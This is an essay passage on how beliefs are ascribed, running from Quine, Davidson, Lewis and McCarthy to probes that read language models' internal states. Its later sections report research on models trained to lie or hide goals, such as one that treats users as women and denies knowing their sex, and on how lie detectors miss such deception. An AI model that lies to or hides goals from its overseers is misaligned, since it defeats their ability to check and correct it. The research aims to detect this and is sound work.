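| One rabbit's ear, then its foot: "Same gavagai?" | Yes | They are the same rabbit | They are parts of the same animal |
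| The ears of two rabbits: "Same gavagai?" | No | They are different rabbits | They are parts of different animals |
| Three rabbits: "Three gavagai?" | Yes | There are three rabbits | There are rabbit parts from three animals |

The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that such adjustments become difficult when words combine. Suppose people deny that a brown rabbit with a white foot is a "white gavagai". The foot is a white rabbit part, so a translation of "gavagai" as "rabbit part" must render "white" as "part of a white animal" and needs another rule for white snow. This clumsiness would count against the translation under McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions, though Quine had claimed only that rival translations exist.

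Quine's general thesis, according to EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine*, is that two systems of translation can each fit all the speakers' dispositions to speak and still not be equivalent. These dispositions include how speakers would answer questions that nobody will ever ask, so more fieldwork would not help a translator choose between the systems. Quine made the same claim about a single speaker. All the sentences of her language could be rearranged without changing any of her dispositions, even though some sentences would change places with others that differed in meaning by any plausible standard.

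Quine's rabbit example supports only part of his claim that translation is indeterminate. The sentences "There's a rabbit" and "There's a rabbit part" are true on the same occasions, so the example concerns what a word refers to. Quine acknowledged in 1970 that it did not show that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate.

### No evidence and no fact

So far this is underdetermination, since several translations fit all the evidence. Quine thought that physics was underdetermined too, because rival theories might fit every possible observation. But he held that there is a fact about which physical theory is right, and no such fact about translation. His argument for indeterminacy goes roughly like this:

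1. Suppose that all the physical facts are settled, including every fact about the speakers' brains and dispositions.
2. Rival translations still fit all of them.
3. No other kind of fact could make one translation right.
4. So neither translation is the right one.

Quine did not prove the second step. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) describes the rabbit example as the basis of Quine's "argument from below", which infers that there is no fact about reference because different schemes classify almost the same sentences as true. Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's conclusion doesn't follow from his criteria for judging translations, because they leave out most of the relevant evidence. This is a good objection to the rabbit example, though a defender of Quine can ask which further evidence would separate the rival translations. *The bifurcation of scientific theories and indeterminacy of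 translation* (1975) argues that the thesis is inconsistent with Quine's own realism.

In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is in an interesting sense a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. How much it matters depends largely on what the describer wants to know. A linguist asking only whether the speaker expects to find food in the bushes can ignore the difference between a rabbit and its undetached parts.

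### Charity

Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) starts from the sentences that a speaker *holds true* and the circumstances in which he does so. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. In Davidson's example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, when it is raining near him. He does so because of what the sentence means and what he believes about the weather.

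When a speaker says something odd, the cause may be a mistaken belief or an unusual use of a word. In a later example of Davidson's, a two-masted boat called a ketch sails past and a man admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may call ketches yawls. Different combinations of belief and meaning can explain his remark, much as different combinations of belief and value could explain the ice-cream seller's bets.

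Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right by her own standards, and then works out what their words must mean:

1. She looks for words that work like "and", "not" and "all", using the sentences that speakers accept whatever happens and the inferences they make.
2. She matches the sentences that speakers accept only at certain times with what is happening at those times. "Es regnet" then comes out true, when someone says it, just if it is raining near that person.
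3. She uses the words she has identified to interpret the remaining sentences, including those on which speakers disagree.

The interpreter ends up with a finite set of rules about words that determines when each of the speaker's sentences is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats these rules as an empirical theory that applies to someone in line at the supermarket as well as to a stranger in the field. The article divides the principle of charity into a principle of coherence, that the speaker's beliefs fit together, and a principle of correspondence, that they are mostly true.

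Charity meets the availability requirement, because the interpreter always has her own view of the world. But making speakers right as often as possible can give the wrong answer. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), Richard Grandy imagined that Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden. If the interpreter takes Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, the remark is true, but Paul has never seen that man. Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead, on which the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that are related to one another and to the world roughly as her own are. On this principle, Paul has an understandable false belief about the man in front of him.

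Davidson also came to put more weight on making a speaker's mistakes intelligible than on counting the speaker's true beliefs. He accepted that several theories might fit a speaker equally well, but compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which record the same temperatures with different numbers. The comparison suits the two readings of "gavagai", since anyone with the table above can convert one into the other, but it suits the ketch example less well, because whether the man misjudged the mast is an ordinary question about what he saw.

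### All the physical facts about Karl

David Lewis gave the interpreter far more information. In his own "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he started from every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he would move in any circumstances. Lewis asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, and said explicitly that he was not asking how anyone could find this out. In McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 terms, he wanted a metaphysically adequate account, so the facts it uses don't have to be available to an interpreter.

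Lewis proposed six constraints on an answer:

- Karl believes and wants roughly what we would, given his evidence and upbringing. This is Lewis's version of charity.
- His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- He takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
- Finitely many reasonably simple rules determine what his sentences mean.
- His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
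- If he believes something that he would express in certain words, then that belief has the content those words express.

The first constraint allows for mistakes like Paul's, because most people who saw a martini glass would expect a martini. Lewis doubted that all the constraints together could leave two very different solutions. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this view a credo, a statement of faith. Lewis expected the physical facts to settle questions that Quine thought they left open.

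Davidson argued instead, in "The Material Mind" (1973), that complete physical knowledge of a person would not replace interpretation. He imagined that engineers who knew all the relevant physics and physiology had built a man called Art, whose body and behaviour were just like a human being's. To find out what Art believed, they would still have to interpret what he said and did, as they would with anyone else. Ascribing a belief to Art means fitting it to his other beliefs and desires by standards of rationality, and Davidson held that nothing in physics corresponds to these standards. He therefore denied that anyone could define beliefs in physical terms. But he did not think that Art had a non-physical mind, and he held that two physically identical beings could not differ mentally.

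In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy agreed that psychology is, in one sense, not reducible to physics. He wrote that the same is true of computer science, because engineers can build any information-processing system from relays, neurons or logic gates, and so do not learn from physics which such systems exist. McCarthy replied that Davidson's stronger claim excluded only first-order definitions of belief, not second-order criteria for judging belief predicates.

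This reply works only if someone can state those criteria in physical and logical terms. But McCarthy's criteria depend on whether a consequence is "obvious", a change of belief is reasonable and behaviour is rational, and Davidson said that physics lacks these standards. McCarthy showed that belief can have definite criteria without a formula for each belief, which Davidson could have accepted.

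### Twenty-eight letters

McCarthy used an analogy to support his view that good ascriptions rarely conflict. Someone solving a cryptogram guesses at the cipher and at parts of the message until the whole text makes sense. The solver never proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. The second-order definition corresponds to the general idea of a cipher, and a belief predicate corresponds to the particular cipher used.

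The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text a solver needs. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so picking one out takes about 88 bits of information. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because a reader can often guess it from the letters around it. The difference of 3.2 bits is the *redundancy* of English. Among all strings of n letters, only about one in 2^(3.2n) is sensible English. The number of wrong keys that turn a cryptogram into sensible English is therefore about 2^(88 − 3.2n):

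| Length of cryptogram | Wrong keys that produce sense |
| --- | --- |
| 3 letters | About 5 × 10²³ |
| 20 letters | About 20 million |
| 28 letters | Fewer than one |
| 40 letters | About one chance in 10¹² |

Many wrong keys give the same reading because they differ only in letters missing from the text. The number falls to one when n is about 88/3.2, or roughly 28 letters. McCarthy gave 21 letters in 2006, which is somewhat low. The estimate depends on the values used for key size and redundancy. Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, notes that Shannon's 1945 memorandum reached 30 letters partly because it mistakenly put the key at 20 decimal digits instead of about 27. With Shannon's redundancy of 0.7 digits per letter, the corrected key would need 38 letters.

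In a letter to Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) used this result against philosophers who imagine a chemistry book that is also a novel in another language. He thought such a book about as likely as a philosopher suffocating because all the air molecules happened to rush away from his nose. He also sent Dennett two sentences whose cryptograms each have more than one solution, and left him to find the second ones. One sentence was "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). The second solution presumably replaces "mort" with "fort" ("strong"). The sentence has 30 letters, but m occurs only once and f not at all, so the rest of the text hardly constrains that letter. McCarthy allowed for cases where an interpretation is settled "except for some minor detail", but here the unsettled letter determines whether the prisoner is alive.

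McIlroy (2003), in *Dual cryptograms*, gives a much longer example. Its 129 letters can be deciphered as a story about a fisherman whom two mermaids get drunk, or as one about a cowboy gambler in love with a birdwatcher. By the formula above, the chance of a second reading at that length is about one in 10⁹⁸. But McIlroy was looking for one, and he allowed very strange English full of names and abbreviations. If sensible English may carry slightly more than 2 bits a letter instead of 1.5, the same arithmetic suggests that at least one such pair of 129-letter texts should exist. The number of solutions therefore depends on how strictly the solver judges what makes sense.

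### Redundancy in what people do

McCarthy wrote in 2006 that the redundancy in a person's or robot's interaction with the world is as real as the redundancy of English, though much harder to quantify. He claimed, as an empirical matter, that sufficiently complex interaction leads to an essentially unique interpretation, and complained that Quine, Hilary Putnam and Dennett seemed to assume the opposite.

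For beliefs, the rules that make most ascriptions absurd play the role of redundancy. Suppose a woman picks up an umbrella, takes the washing indoors and utters a word that people use on wet days. Almost any beliefs chosen at random would make these actions senseless. The belief that it is raining makes sense of all three, and each further action tests it again. A belief that affects only one action is tested much less, like the letter m in the French sentence.

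A solver recognises a correct solution because he already knows English. A describer needs equivalent knowledge of what a sensible mind is like, which the principle of charity and McCarthy's criteria for belief predicates provide. Even if exactly one ascription meets those standards, it is unique only relative to them. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to determine an agent's goals.

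The key to a substitution cipher stays at 88 bits however long the message is, but people acquire new beliefs all the time. Suppose that the uncertainty among the possible ascriptions starts at H bits, that each action removes D bits, and that the agent's new beliefs add k bits between actions. After n actions, about H + kn − Dn bits remain, which falls as n grows only if D is greater than k. McCarthy mentions the corresponding condition for ciphers in his letter: the key must be much shorter than the information in the message. His criteria help to meet this condition by favouring predicates that ascribe few beliefs, which change slowly. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a person, so the analogy explains why an ascription might be unique but doesn't show that it is.

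### Cats, cherries and natural properties

In the letter, McCarthy also wrote that rival interpretations arise only when a problem has some symmetry. Putnam had described a symmetry that every language has. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" in terms of cherries and trees. A simpler version swaps just one cat, Tom, with one cherry:

1. Let "Tom" refer to the cherry.
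2. Let "is a cat" apply to the cherry and to every cat except Tom.
3. Change every other word in the same way, so that "is on the mat" applies to the cherry if Tom is on the mat.
4. "Tom is a cat" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before.

More text cannot expose this swap, because the swap leaves the truth of every sentence unchanged. McCarthy could reply that it does not affect a belief predicate either. The describer still writes "Tom is on the mat" beside the same states of the agent, and anyone who reinterprets those words has reinterpreted the describer's language. This reply is good enough for using belief predicates, but it doesn't explain why either person's words refer to cats.

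Lewis explained this in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) by arguing that some properties are more *natural* than others. Cats resemble one another in many ways, whereas the things in step 2 form an arbitrary collection. He held that, other things being equal, the right interpretation assigns the more natural properties. He applied the idea to beliefs and desires as well, since an interpreter can always rationalise ordinary behaviour by attributing bizarre beliefs and equally bizarre desires.

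Natural properties could give McCarthy's criterion of economy an objective basis. An ascription that is short in one describer's language may be long in another's, but whether a property is natural doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. Interpreters would have to accept an additional fact about the world, and they would still have to judge how natural it is to be a cat compared with being a cat under ten years old. Wolfgang Schwarz argued in "Against Magnetism" (2014) that Lewis never held that naturalness directly helps to fix what words mean, and that Lewis's account of language gives good reasons to reject this view.

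### What we would notice about our friends

McCarthy also argued in 1979 that if systems of practical interest had radically different but equally good ascriptions, "we would notice unresolvable ambiguities" in what we say our acquaintances believe.

People do notice some differences in how they interpret a person's mind. For example, a man says he trusts his business partner but checks the accounts every night, and his friends disagree about whether he does trust him. But they still agree on nearly everything else about him, including that he has a partner and that the accounts exist. This supports McCarthy's claim about radical differences.

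The argument is weaker against rivals that nobody has thought of. Friends share a language and similar ideas about how a sensible person thinks, so they tend to make the same ascription. They would agree just as fully if other standards led to a different ascription that worked equally well. The ice-cream seller's neighbours, watching only his bets, would probably agree that he expects rain and notice no ambiguity. McCarthy's test works best for finding rivals that ordinary standards already allow.

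In *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy (1983) treated belief as "essentially approximate" and accepted that different people and machines will have somewhat different rules for ascribing it. He argued that this does not make belief subjective, because second-order definitions can state what the rules have in common. On this view, we should expect disagreement about borderline cases, and uniqueness can only mean that the good ascriptions nearly agree.

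### Two patterns in the same behaviour

Dennett took a position between Quine and the realists. In "True Believers" (1981), he held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour one can predict reliably and extensively by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He imagined Martians who predict everything people do from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern because they would not see that many different movements of a broker's fingers or voice can place the same order for shares.

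Dennett also discussed the thermostat. If the same device were moved from the wall to a tank of water, it would control the water's temperature, so nothing inside it makes its states about a room. If an engineer adds more senses and more kinds of action, the device becomes harder to connect to a different environment without changing how it works, and fewer interpretations fit. McCarthy's appeal to complex interaction is very similar. But Dennett did not think that such additions had to leave exactly one interpretation.

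Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) counts a pattern as real if it allows someone to describe the data more briefly than by listing them one by one, even if the description contains errors. For example, a plain list of 100 yes-or-no decisions takes 100 bits. If an ascription takes 20 bits to state and predicts 90 of the decisions correctly, identifying the ten mistakes takes about 44 more bits, for a total of about 64.

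A second ascription might also predict 90 of the 100 decisions but get a different ten wrong. The two would then disagree about 20 decisions, and both patterns would be real by Dennett's test. He held that there may be no deeper fact about which of them gives the person's real beliefs. His view goes further than Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, because the two ascriptions make different predictions and have no conversion between them.

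The example also limits how far good rivals can differ. Two ascriptions that are each right about 90% of such decisions must agree on at least 80%. If an observer could learn to tell when the first would fail and the second succeed, a combined ascription might be more accurate than either. Dennett's claim depends on cases where no such improvement is possible. He did not show that such cases are common, and he knew how difficult good rivals are to produce. The crossword with two complete solutions that he printed in *Intuition Pumps* (2013) was only four squares wide.

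*Interpretationism* is the view that what someone believes depends on which interpretation of them is best. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), the British philosopher Robert Williams defended a version of Lewis's account in which the best interpretation makes a person as reasonable as possible, given the person's evidence and dispositions to act. He argued that this requirement can partly replace the appeal to natural properties. Someone who has seen many green emeralds reasons better by expecting the next one to be green than by expecting it to be "green if found before Tuesday, otherwise blue". The interpreter therefore has a reason to ascribe the ordinary concept to her without a separate rule about natural properties.

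Adam Pautz raised a difficulty for such accounts in "Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory" (2021). An interpreter cannot judge whether a person's beliefs are reasonable before knowing what evidence the person has, and that evidence already has content, for example that something looks red. Pautz argued that conscious experience supplies this content and that interpretation comes afterwards. Williams also put perception before belief, but explained the content of perception by the functions of perceptual states. If either is right, Lewis's interpreter must settle what Karl perceives before working out what he believes.

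## A language model whose internals can be read

Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, which is more than anyone will ever know about a real person. Researchers have something close to this for a *language model*, a program that continues a text by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis's problem is therefore closer to a real-life task for AI systems than for people. The model also answers questions in English, so its interpreter doesn't have to start with an unknown language, as in Quine's "Gavagai" example. Yet people still disagree about what such a model believes, and whether it believes anything.

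The model turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates a word's list using the lists for that word and the words before it. The model then uses the final list for the last word to calculate a probability for every possible next word. For example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability after "New Orleans is in". The numbers in the lists are the model's *activations*, and the fixed numbers that determine how the layers transform them are its *weights*.

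Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, change any of them and run the model again, or start any number of copies from the same state. Edward Moore's experimenter had only one copy of a four-state machine, and so had to choose which question to ask.

Asking a model what it believes is not enough. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) noted that models often state falsehoods confidently. A model's answer also need not draw on any record of its beliefs, because the model only has to produce the kind of answer that its training favoured. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) also ruled out using bets to measure a model's beliefs, since a model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. They proposed examining the model's internals instead.

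### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small program, separate from the model, that sorts the model's activations into two classes, "true" and "false". Researchers make one like this:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activations for its last word at one layer. Only the last word's activations can contain information from the whole statement.
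3. They adjust the probe until it gives numbers near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The probe receives only the activations, never the words.
4. They test it on statements about a different subject.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion weights and 60 layers. A probe trained on the last layer, using statements about other subjects, correctly classified 83% of statements about science.

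The next test used negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half were true, so guessing would get 50% right. The probes got 41% at the last layer and 37% at two earlier ones. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have got about 17%, since it would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original. The probes therefore detected something between truth and whatever a sentence shares with its negation.

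Many other properties coincide with truth in a probe's training set. Instead of truth alone, the probe could detect whether a statement is both true and easy to check online, or whether most people believe it. Researchers can add negated statements to the training set, but they cannot separate truth from every such property, because they can only label statements whose truth is not in dispute. The probe is therefore least trustworthy on disputed questions, where readers most want to know what the model believes.

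A method published by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022 does without labels. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the numbers p⁺ and p⁻, training makes this sum as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises outputs that do not add up to 1. The second penalises outputs near 1/2, since otherwise the probe could output 1/2 for everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80%.

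On LLaMA 30b the probes achieved very low sums but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest score the method allows. At the last layer, the average answer was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probe had apparently learned to detect the word "not", so its answers were almost perfectly coherent but unrelated to whether the statements were true. Many other properties would also pass the coherence test. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is either false or not widely believed always add up to 1.

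The method also cannot measure how strongly a model believes something. If a model leans slightly towards a statement, answers of 0.6 and 0.4 would be appropriate, but the sum that the method minimizes is 0.16 for those answers and 0.0001 for answers of 0.99 and 0.01.

Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagined a forecaster who is always right about share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's beliefs but contradict them, and the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions.

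### Four standards and McCarthy's seven

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling something inside a model a representation of belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the beliefs that researchers decode are mostly true on subjects the model should know about.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and do not depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "The dog is to the left of the cup."
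- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and people.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation to determine what it writes.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the model's activations. Suppose they make the model represent "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella. This is evidence that the representation was guiding the advice. The uncle's reversed predictions fail this test.

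McCarthy's criteria for a belief predicate cover some of the same ground:

| McCarthy | Herrmann and Levinstein |
| --- | --- |
| Beliefs are consistent and include obvious consequences | Coherence |
| The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | Use, but without assuming goals |
| The predicate is economical | Uniformity, in part |
| Beliefs change in a reasonable way | Left open |
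| The machine believes what it asserts | No counterpart |
| The machine has beliefs about its own state | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Accuracy |

Economy and uniformity both exclude ad hoc ascriptions, such as the lamp's belief about Waterloo. Economy limits the number of beliefs ascribed to a machine, and uniformity limits the number of rules used to identify that machine's beliefs.

The missing criterion about assertions is understandable, because a probe that is supposed to catch insincere answers cannot start by presuming sincerity.

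Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the accuracy standard resembles Davidson's principle of charity. McCarthy did not require a machine's beliefs to be true. A model trained entirely on false documents would fail the accuracy standard, even if it drew sensible conclusions from them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but thought reasonableness was much harder to test.

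The evidence available in 2024 was mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that changing a model's apparent representation of truth changed its answers about whether statements were true, which is evidence that the model uses the representation. But the representation seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity and coherence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) questions the two-way classification and proposes a probe with more than two classes. This seems sensible, since a two-class probe labels a statement true or false even when the model has no view on it.

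### Beliefs that researchers put there

It is easier to test for a belief if one knows which belief to expect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta model, one false belief at a time and examined how deeply it held it. Their 24 claims ranged from recent events that the model could hardly have known about to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In their main example, cakes bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

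- *Prompting* puts a persuasive text in front of the conversation.
- *Model editing* changes selected weights to replace one association with another.
- *Document training* continues the model's training on 40,000 generated articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

Some tests never mentioned the claim. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the instructions warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to rely on common sense. In still others, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

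Prompted and document-trained models both used the false claims in indirect tasks, except for some of the most absurd ones. Edited models mostly did not use the claims. When challenged, the prompted models often gave the claim up, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. In a separate test of document training on Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

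These results suggest that document training can produce something much more like a belief than a repeated phrase. However, another language model judged most of the answers, and the researchers left out those it rated ambiguous, so the reported rates exclude the cases in which the trained model's belief was hardest to determine.

An ordinary truth probe mostly classified the false claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, in both prompted and document-trained models. Someone relying only on the probe would therefore say that a prompted model believes cakes bake at 450°F, even though cross-examination would often indicate that it does not.

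Slocum and colleagues then put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the false claims, but missed all the document-trained claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. When it did identify a false claim, it may have detected something other than the model's disbelief, because it responded partly to how "normal" a statement was, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

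The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A belief predicate B(s,p) can describe this, because it may ascribe the belief in one state and not in another. But the shift in belief fits badly with McCarthy's criterion of reasonable change, since a request for criticism gives the model no new information about gravity.

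### The shortage of genuine lies

Many researchers want to know what models believe so that they can catch models that deceive their developers. To test a lie detector, they need examples they know are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers mostly lack such examples, for three reasons.

Some deception is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any belief about what its predator thinks, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may also be acting on reflex. A model prompted to act as a dishonest trader may be playing a part, with no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that an answer that contradicts an earlier one is still sincere.

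The usual way of labelling lies does not exclude these possibilities. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This assumes that the model still held the correct belief while following the instructions, which is plausible for the capital of France but less so for a long role-play.

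von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes on role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. One explanation is that a probe can seem to recognise falsehood when it is really recognising the character.

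A detector of false statements may also miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A plum seller could do this by telling a buyer "we pick plums every morning" when the plums for sale were picked a month ago.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to obtain genuine lies from language models. In *Did you lie?*, they define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

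They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion weights. These models reason in writing before they answer. For each hidden behaviour, the researchers wrote an instruction, collected replies that followed it, and trained the model to reply that way without the instruction. One model treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to put "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes the feminine "allée" and explains in its written reasoning that it did so because of the user's sex. When a user asks directly whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing and answers that it has no information.

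This is good evidence by McCarthy's standards, because the ascribed belief explains a grammatical choice the researchers had not asked about, and the model has a goal that accounts for its false answer.

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors and scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that do not read the written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were prompted to lie. On the trained models, two fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the third, a probe that examines activations after the question "Did you lie?", fell to 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82.

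The test's design partly explains that last score. To show that a model held a hidden belief, the researchers had to detect it, and they looked for it in the written reasoning, so the test excluded models whose hidden beliefs never appeared there. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and conclude that no current detector can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence.

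They also tested four detectors on prompted lies in 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights, and all four worked better on more capable models. This is encouraging, but the models were instructed to lie, and Smith and colleagues distrust such lies as evidence. Earlier figures also warrant caution. One group reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers, but after correcting an error in the published code, Cooney and colleagues found that it caught 73%.

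### What models report about themselves

A model's own account of its honesty carries some information. The AI company Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that asking models whether their own statements were truthful was a strong way to detect lies, including lies that researchers had trained them to tell. On average, this method had a 0.82 probability of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. The best method, which used a model with extra honesty training as the judge, reached 0.88. But the models had learned to lie without learning to defend their lies in other contexts, so they were easier to question than models that had learned both.

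Written reasoning is another kind of self-report. It helped to expose the model that treats every user as a woman, but it does not always match the actual causes of an answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. Written reasoning can also omit beliefs that affected the answer. A stated belief is therefore evidence to compare with behaviour, much as the plum seller's statement about freshness would be for the arbitrator.

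### The case for beliefs and the case against

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems have beliefs. Their main examples are *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. On a dispositional account, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. An agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they wanted, and used their replies in its plans. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without ascribing to the agent this goal and some beliefs about the guests. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett would accept the same evidence.

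This argument is strong because it uses the same evidence people use to ascribe beliefs to each other. A critic can reply that it works best for the agent's files, where the programmer has already decided which sentences record observations and which record goals. A bare language model has no such files, and its dispositions can change with the wording of a request, as the inverse cube law example showed. Chalmers answers that people are unreliable too. If a model consistently gives the same answer, this suggests a belief, and if its answers vary, it may be making different judgements at different times. That seems right for simple facts such as the location of Paris, but it does not help decide what a model believes about gravity.

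The classic argument against attributing beliefs to a language model is that it only predicts words. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model has no notion of truth. He compared it to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge, though saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech.

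Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument infers how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet tracking the truth helped them do so. A model may likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Experiments with a network that plays the board game Othello support this reply. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different piece on a square, its moves suited the altered board, so the network was using this information rather than only storing it as an encyclopedia does. The experiments show that a system trained to predict sequences can have a model of the world, but not that every language model has one for every subject.

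Another objection is harder to answer by experiment. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts a tendency to have certain conscious experiences as part of belief, so he considers a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but has no experiences a borderline case of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most theories of belief don't require such a tendency.

Others hold that the evidence is still inconclusive. Levinstein and Herrmann called the question largely empirical, and Smith and colleagues warn that a model's beliefs and goals may be underdetermined in the worst case. The best argument for waiting is that the tests give conflicting results, as they did for the model with a prompted belief about cakes. A defender of beliefs can reply that a failed probe is weak evidence that beliefs are absent. People ascribe beliefs to their neighbours without requiring a single "truth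 signal" in the brain. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves describe uniformity as a practical requirement, since a model might track truth piecemeal, in ways people find hard to decode.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what is being ascribed to the model. Stable answers are enough to predict that a model will place Paris in France, but they don't show that it has no hidden goal, because a model that was good at hiding one would give stable answers too.

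### From a list of numbers to a sentence

Chalmers proposes a *thought log*, a running record of what a system believes, wants and intends. For a chess program, the log might record that the program wants to win, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and therefore intends to make that move. A complete list of the program's activations at that moment would contain none of these entries.

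Unlike the particles in McCarthy and Hayes's example, the model's numbers are on a disk, so the list meets the availability requirement for the machine's internal state, but it does not meet the expressive requirement. A reader cannot record that the model takes the user to be a woman in a language that only lists activations, because far too many lists fit that description and he does not know which ones.

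Even with unlimited time, someone with the whole list would need a theory that connects activations with beliefs to work out what the model believes. The theories Chalmers reviews mostly combine two ideas: a state represents whatever it normally correlates with, and it represents whatever would make sense of its effects. No complete theory exists. Many philosophers also think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings, which the list leaves out.

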